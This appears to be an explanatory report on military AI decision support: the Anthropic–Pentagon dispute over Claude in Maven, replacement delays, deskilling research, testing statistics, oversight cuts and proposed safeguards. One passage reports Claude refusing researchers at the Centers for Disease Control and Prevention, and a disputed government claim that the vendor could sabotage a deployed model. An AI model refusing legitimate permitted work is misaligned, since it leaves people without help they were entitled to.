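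The dispute started over a different product in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise the department would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

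After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Claude was still in Maven when the United States attacked Iran the next day.

### What each side argued

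Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a separate reason for each restriction in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these records into a full picture of anyone's life, which the law does not yet address. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence, but thought current models too unreliable to run them, and offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability. He added that, as far as Anthropic knew, neither restriction had held back military use of Claude.

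The Pentagon's main argument was about who decides. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), officials said that both restrictions have many grey areas, that the Pentagon cannot argue individual cases with a private company, and that the military has its own rules for the tools it buys. A Pentagon spokesman also denied any interest in using AI for mass surveillance, according to DW.

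Software that ranks targets for an officer who approves each one in 20 seconds is close to an autonomous weapon, and a company and an army could disagree in good faith about whether it counts as one. No commander would want to telephone a company for permission in the middle of an operation, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the department called each time.

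The department also argued that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. In a four-page memo, Michael warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed on the department's systems, and cannot see what users type. The restrictions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

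A narrower worry remains, because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could train it to refuse certain tasks. The government cited a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. A refusal is still dangerous if a headquarters discovers it during a battle, but the department can test for refusals in advance, and it was already testing every new Claude model before approving it.

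Michael later described the restrictions more broadly, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That fits poorly with the court's finding that only two restrictions were still in dispute, and with Amodei's statement, which lists operational planning among Claude's existing military uses.

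### Seven months to change a model

The Pentagon could not easily switch to another model. According to CSIS, Michael admitted that "we were single-threaded on one vendor" and said that connecting a model to classified systems takes far more work than running it on a public cloud. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

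On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to several people, the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran. They also described Claude as embedded in Maven, but the article gives no date for Maven's last use of it, so Michael may have been right about Maven. On 5 October an official confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after the order and more than five weeks past the six-month deadline.

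Palantir says its software works with any model, which is probably true of the design. But the Pentagon still had to get other models approved for classified networks, and staff presumably had to adjust tools they had built around Claude. Lauren Kahn of CSET told the BBC that the delay shows "these things are not just plug and play".

There is no public sign that Maven ever lost its language functions. Claude kept working while the department installed its replacements, and Amodei had promised to keep it available for as long as required. The seven months therefore show how long an orderly replacement takes. If Claude had become unavailable on the first day of the war, Maven would have had no language model for more than a month, by Stanley's estimate. Its maps, detections and fire orders might still have kept working.

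It is hard to tell whether the new models are better, because the Pentagon has published no comparison. Vincent reports Michael as saying that Maven's users like recent versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude and find xAI's Grok much faster than either, but Michael had a strong incentive to say so. A former senior defence official told the BBC that there had been concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools.

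Michael's lesson that relying on a single model was a mistake is sensible regardless of who was right, because the chosen model could also have fallen behind its competitors. Using several models also gives each supplier less power over the customer, but it protects less well against a disagreement that all the suppliers share. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As OpenAI describes them, those limits closely resemble the two that ended Anthropic's contract, but the public does not know how the contracts word them or who would settle a disputed case.

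### The dispute in December 2026

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and courts have reached different conclusions about the designations. On 27 August, a California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and that the designation under one of those laws was invalid. It added that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

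On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks, and that the company's good intentions made no difference, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not dispute the California ruling. They read the second law as covering any supplier that creates a risk, whereas the first requires a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought that both laws require one, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

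On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision was known as of early December. For now, Claude remains barred from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon.

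Claude's use is spreading elsewhere in the government. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that a deal announced on 27 October gives civilian agencies a 40 percent discount, and that Anthropic says about 500 federal, state and local organisations use the model. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Anthropic was among six companies that met the administration's AI task force on 3 December to discuss an accord on AI controls. The Pentagon may yet want Claude back, and the experience of 2026 suggests that reinstating it would also take months.

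### Allies and an American supplier

Allies that buy Maven depend on both Palantir and the US government. On 27 November, Poland signed a five-year deal worth about $300 million for the system. Its defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that all servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces and that Poland would hold "all the keys", according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

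Servers in Poland protect against a cut cable and some kinds of outside access to the data. But Palantir will still write and update the software, as the newsletter points out, and the public accounts do not say what Poland could keep running if the contract ended. In June, by contrast, France said its domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French supplier. Kosiniak-Kamysz answered that no European company offers anything comparable and that sharing a system with NATO has value in itself. Both points are fair, but sharing a system also means that a fault or a political quarrel could affect many allies at once.

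The American government has shown that it can restrict access to AI models at short notice. On 12 June it reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it lifted them on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho. The controls did not concern Maven, but eighteen days without access would be a long time for an ally at war. NATO's version of Maven is somewhat better protected because it uses a French-made language model and its own servers.

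### Do people lose the skill?

The best evidence on lost skills comes from other professions. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had much more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This is a concern for a military staff, whose work consists almost entirely of mental tasks.

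In medicine, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on doctors who look for growths in the bowel at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the video. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth of the type that can become cancer in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the two periods were only months apart. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

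Both studies concern people who already had the skill, whereas *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, looked at people learning a new one. In it, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish the task significantly faster, and averaged 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things generally did better on the test than those who let it write the code. The test came straight after a short task, so it is weak evidence of what people would know after a year.

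How far these results transfer depends on the job. An analyst who searches drone video for vehicles does work quite like the Polish doctors', and could plausibly become less alert in the same way. Planners' work is more like the pilots'. The programming experiment raises a concern about young officers who learn air tasking through Maven from the start, because they would have no old skill to recover. None of the three studies involved soldiers, a team, or an enemy, so they support the direction of the effect but can't be used to estimate its size in a headquarters.

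### Were the older systems any safer?

Defenders of Maven can fairly reply that the older arrangement of eight or nine separate systems was fragile too. If a task needs eight systems that each work 99 percent of the time and fail independently, it can go ahead only 92 percent of the time. A single platform that works 99 percent of the time is better on that measure.

When one of eight separate systems stops, the other seven still work and staff can often find a way around the gap, but the failure of a single shared platform can stop every task in the headquarters. The older, separate systems also kept staff in practice because they still had to do so much by hand.

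Interchangeable models solve part of the problem. If the platform and its one language model each work 99 percent of the time, independently of each other, language functions are unavailable for about 174 hours a year. Adding two more models that can take over at once cuts this to about 88 hours, nearly all of it due to the platform. A fourth model would barely help. The remaining risk lies with Palantir's software, the servers and the network, so a headquarters needs a second way of working when any of these fail.

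Staff can prepare a simple fallback for an outage. They can keep local copies of the latest map, the no-strike list and the stock reports, agree on a short format for radio reports, and write down which jobs come first. The copies need a date on every page. A no-strike list printed last week will omit a school added yesterday, so a force should attack fewer fixed targets during an outage.

Staff also have to practise working without the software. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary, and brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks. After nine years, the navy still had people who could teach the subject. Practising one day a month would take about 5 percent of a staff's working time.

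Armed forces have published little about what happens when the system is unavailable. The public accounts of the Scarlet Dragon exercises describe what soldiers achieved with Maven, but there seems to be no published result for the same soldiers without it. Running an exercise with the software switched off would be cheap, and it would provide a measured figure to replace the invented 6 percent in the example above.

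## How are these systems tested and made safer?

Armed forces can test an AI decision-support system in a laboratory, in a field exercise, alongside the process it will replace, or once it is in use. Each method reveals different faults, but rare faults are expensive to find with any of them. In the United States, the office that oversees operational testing lost about half of its civilian posts between May 2025 and January 2026, while the use of Maven was spreading through the armed forces.

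### What each kind of test can find

| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Wrong labels, weak spots such as snow, differences between versions | Old records, network faults, careless review |
| Field exercise | Confusing displays, slow connections, staff mistakes | Rare failures, the strain of a real war |
| Trial alongside the existing process | Disagreements on real, current data | Mistakes that both processes make |
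| Monitoring in use | Faults that appear after an update or a change of conditions | Mistakes that nobody ever discovers |

In the laboratory, testers run the software on cases whose right answers they know. They can change one condition at a time and repeat the test on every new version. The results are worth little if the developers have already tuned the software on the same cases. GAO noted in a 2026 audit of AI purchases that, under government-wide purchasing guidance, independent evaluators should use data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resembles the data the software handles in use. Officials at NIST, the US standards agency, told the auditors that universal AI tests do not exist because the products vary too much.

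An exercise adds people, networks and time pressure, and organisers can learn more from it by planting mistakes. If they slip 20 outdated records into a list of 400 targets and the staff catch 14, the catch rate is 70 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 88 percent.

Testers can run new software alongside the existing process, on the same data, without anyone acting on its output. If the two disagree on 50 of 1,000 targets, testers can concentrate on those 50. This comparison won't reveal mistakes that both make, such as trusting the same outdated database entry. It also can't show whether people will check less once they rely on the software.

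Monitoring can find faults that appear later, though it takes time. Suppose a team checks 100 random outputs a week and raises an alarm if it finds four or more errors. If the normal error rate is 1 percent, the team will raise a false alarm about once a year. If the rate rises to 3 percent, the team has about a one-in-three chance of noticing each week, so it will take almost three weeks on average.

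### Why rare failures need thousands of trials

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failure in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the highest *p* that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean run. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column of the table applies this bound to the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war.

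| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 13,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,300 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 130 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 13 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 1 |

To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The true failure rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total. Even a system that fails once in 2,000 uses, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

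Independent trials are harder to collect than they seem. A drone camera can record 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they may all show the same truck. Hundreds of solutions to one planning problem, like those in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, may also share one mistake.

### New conditions and new versions

The upper bound on the failure rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 150 of the 3,000 failure-free trials took place in snow, the upper bound for snow is 2 percent, compared with 0.1 percent overall.

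Croxton reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief listed force readiness and budgeting data among Maven's growing uses. Years of using Maven for targeting are weak evidence of how well it predicts which units are ready to fight.

A software update also weakens the result, because the failure-free trials tested the old version. Testers can rerun the old cases automatically to catch newly introduced faults with little effort. But developers who have seen those cases may have fixed the system's errors on them one by one, so testers also need fresh cases. If updates came every 90 days, as in Maven's early development, testing each one on 3,000 fresh cases would require about 33 new cases a day, and somebody would have to establish the right answer to each.

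Testers can reduce this burden if they know what changed. A retrained detector might need testing on 3,000 images, but a new map colour is unlikely to. But a small change in one component can affect another. If a new detector gives higher scores than the old one, fusion software calibrated to the old scores will produce confidence estimates that are too high, even if the new detector is better.

### Testing the model and testing the process

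To find errors in data and staff work, testers have to follow a case from the first record to the final approval. Even a perfect vision model, for example, would not have corrected the target record at Minab.

Suppose the detector mislabels 1 percent of targets, 3 percent of target records are out of date, and reviewers catch half of these mistakes. If no target has both mistakes, about 2 percent of approved targets are wrong. A laboratory test of the detector would show only its 1 percent error rate.

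| Improvement | Wrong targets after review |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Halve the detector's errors | 1.75% |
| Halve the number of outdated records | 1.25% |
| Reviewers catch 75% of mistakes instead of 50% | 1.0% |

In this example, money would be best spent on better review, then on better records. A force that tested only the detector would probably buy a better detector instead. The right priority depends on the real error rates, which armed forces can learn only by testing the whole process.

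### Who tests American systems

The company that builds a system tests it first. The Pentagon then runs developmental tests to check whether it works as designed, and operational tests in which ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions. Congress set up an independent office, DOT&E, in 1983 to oversee operational tests after scandals that included M-16 rifle malfunctions in Vietnam, according to a letter from two members of Congress quoted in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

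Testers admit that AI is difficult to test. USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, describes the methods and tools as still emerging. DOT&E considers dedicated operational tests insufficient on their own for complex software and AI, and wants to use data from a system's whole life. The Army's test command already collects some data during units' ordinary training. DVIDS's *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* credits this approach with helping to field an air-defence vehicle in four years instead of seven to 15. This is the command's own account, and it concerns a vehicle, which changes less often than software.

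DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) surveys military testing broadly, though most of the systems it covers are ships, aircraft, missiles and conventional software. The office judged 16 of 26 tests adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. The reasons for the lower ratings included a lack of operational testing before early use and differences between the version troops tested and the one they received.

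Where there was enough data, the office found four of 11 systems effective, or 36 percent, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. This drop could easily be chance, since a group of 11 would do that badly about one time in five at the old rate. It found only three of 13 systems suitable for use, a judgement that covers reliability, safety and training. That is 23 percent, compared with 48 percent earlier, so chance is a less likely explanation for this drop.

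The office's list of 173 programmes under its oversight on 30 September 2025 does not include Maven under that name. Maven was not yet a programme of record at the time. In a March 2026 order, Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg promised that programme-of-record status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). He also told officials to adjust the timetable if any part of the transition would harm Maven's delivery to its users. In principle, this could allow them to postpone a test, though the article mentions no case of that.

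The Pentagon has asked for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). Several sources told DefenseScoop that the department had disclosed very little about its near-term progress in turning scattered uses of Maven into a system that works across the commands.

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

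In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the results:

| | Before the cut | After the cut | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Posts for land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | 173 |

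The number of programmes per post rose from about three to about four, even though the office removed a third of the programmes from its list, partly by merging entries. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought troops were more likely to receive systems with undocumented faults. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

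These figures do not show that any particular AI system became less safe. But AI needs specialists in data analysis and software integration, as DOT&E points out, and an office that has lost half its posts will find it harder to build that expertise. In one small project, the office is writing and testing procedures for staff who use language models to summarise documents at the headquarters that defend North America. The aim is to save time without losing accuracy.

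GAO also found that Maven's early contracts did not define requirements clearly, so officials could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed. Officials have since added performance measures, and they gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. The Pentagon did not require officials to record such lessons for other buyers, but it has agreed to a GAO recommendation to do so.

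In a separate audit of testing policy, GAO recommended involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and using continuous feedback from users. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The law of war applies to every attack, whatever software helped to plan it, but most of the specific American rules on military AI apply to weapons.

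| Rule | Does it cover decision support? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No, it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Binding within the Pentagon |
| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | Yes | Not legally binding |
| Defence act for fiscal year 2026, section 1533 | It provides for a common framework to assess AI models | Law |
| Defence bill for fiscal year 2027 | Both chambers' drafts would force the release of the Minab report | Under negotiation in mid-October 2026 |

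Directive 3000.09 requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If an officer fires a missile at a building that Maven ranked first, the directive may cover the missile but not Maven's ranking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this gap comes from a mistaken belief that advice leaves human judgement intact. They want to extend the directive to decision-support systems.

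The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, including decision support. Under the declaration, states should define each system's uses, test it within those uses throughout its life, train the people who rely on it and keep its data sources and design open to audit. These commitments match the known failures well, but nobody inspects states for compliance or penalizes them for violations.

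Under section 1533, a Pentagon team is to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing in the meantime. The framework might not cover old records and rushed reviews, depending on how the team defines what it assesses.

The House draft of the new defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the Minab report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, according to The Straits Times. The Senate draft also covers other investigations of civilian harm.

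### Comparing the safeguards

Most proposals address one part of the problem. The costs in the table are judgements based on the proposals and the examples below.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person accountable for each attack | Nobody owns a mistake | Unclear responsibility for the Minab record | Small, unless it adds reviews |
| Procurement standards | Untested conditions, missing records | Maven's early contracts | Delays purchases and some updates |
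| Training and certification | Misplaced trust, misuse | Limited support from experiments on reviewers | Time away from other work |
| Date and source labels | Old or copied evidence | Strong in the Minab case, few measured results | Small, plus time to check flagged records |
| Legal minimum decision time | Approval without thought | Mostly indirect | Seconds per target |

Accountability takes little effort if it only means recording a name, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want an operator to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. If that added five minutes at each of four stages, 1,000 targets would take 333 extra hours of work, or almost 17 hours for each of 20 teams. The extra time might be worthwhile for buildings in cities, but it would be hard to justify for a missile launcher in open desert that is about to fire.

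Procurement standards can settle questions that an officer has no time to investigate in a war. ARI proposes that every system come with a document listing its training data, tested conditions, known failures and unsuitable uses. A commander moving from desert to snow could then see whether anyone had tested the detector in snow. The document would need revising after each important update to the system. Independent testers should check it, because a supplier that writes its own has a reason to make it flattering.

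A one-day training course for Maven's 100,000 users would take 100,000 working days. CSET sensibly recommends formal examinations only for people involved in lethal operations. It also recommends regularly certifying whole units and giving each unit an officer who records and reports AI mistakes. These records would help other units even if the training had little effect.

Date and source labels would probably improve safety the most for the effort involved, because many of the failures described earlier involved old or copied data. Suppose that labels flag 100 of 1,000 target records as old, and that an analyst needs ten minutes to compare each with a recent image. Twenty analysts could check all 100 in 50 minutes. But commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before Minab, so labels need to be combined with a rule, for example that no fixed site goes on the strike list without a recent image.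 Palantir's later changes to Maven may catch more old records, but no published figures show how many.

The *legal minimum* suits decision support least. ARI proposes that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. ARI bases the figure on research, including a study of drivers in automated cars, which suggests that people need at least three seconds to grasp a situation and gain little after about seven, but recognising a hazard on the road is much simpler than judging who is inside a building.

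A five-second delay per target would add only 83 minutes of work for 1,000 targets, but it would do little good, since the Israeli officer who reported spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target already exceeded that minimum. ARI itself calls the delay a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee. A legal minimum for decision support would do more good if it specified what the reviewer must examine, such as a recent image and one independent source.

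### The military case for moving quickly

Opponents of slower adoption argue that the older process also kills people by mistake. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and that an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. If a new tool makes fewer mistakes than the staff it helps, each month of delay leads to deaths the tool could have prevented. An enemy who adopts AI sooner may also find and strike its targets first.

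Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes Hegseth making a similar argument about weapons in general in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops get useful equipment sooner. But a fault missed in testing becomes an operational risk when troops start to use the system, and civilians may bear much of that risk.

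A better argument for fast adoption is that people learn by using the tools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to put new tools into command centres during real operations, so that users can discover what works and engineers can fix problems. Maven improved this way after a poor first trial. The two authors also want teams at each major command to support data and evaluation, which would make the fast approach considerably safer.

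Finding faults early can prevent many wrong decisions. Suppose a headquarters makes 100 decisions a day and gets two wrong. New software should cut that to one, but a hidden fault could raise it to eight.

| Choice over 30 days | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Keep the old process | 60 |
| Adopt software that works | 30 |
| Adopt faulty software and notice after 30 days | 240 |
| Adopt faulty software, notice after 10 days and go back to the old process | 120 |

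If it takes 30 days to notice a fault, adopting a system immediately reduces the expected number of mistakes only when the chance of a fault is below about 14 percent. If it takes ten days, the limit rises to about 33 percent. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and staff can return to the old process only if they still practise it.

Quick adoption makes more sense for supply planning, where a wrong stock figure comes to light when the truck arrives. Mistakes in strikes on buildings can stay hidden for much longer, so there is a stronger case for more testing before systems are used to plan them.
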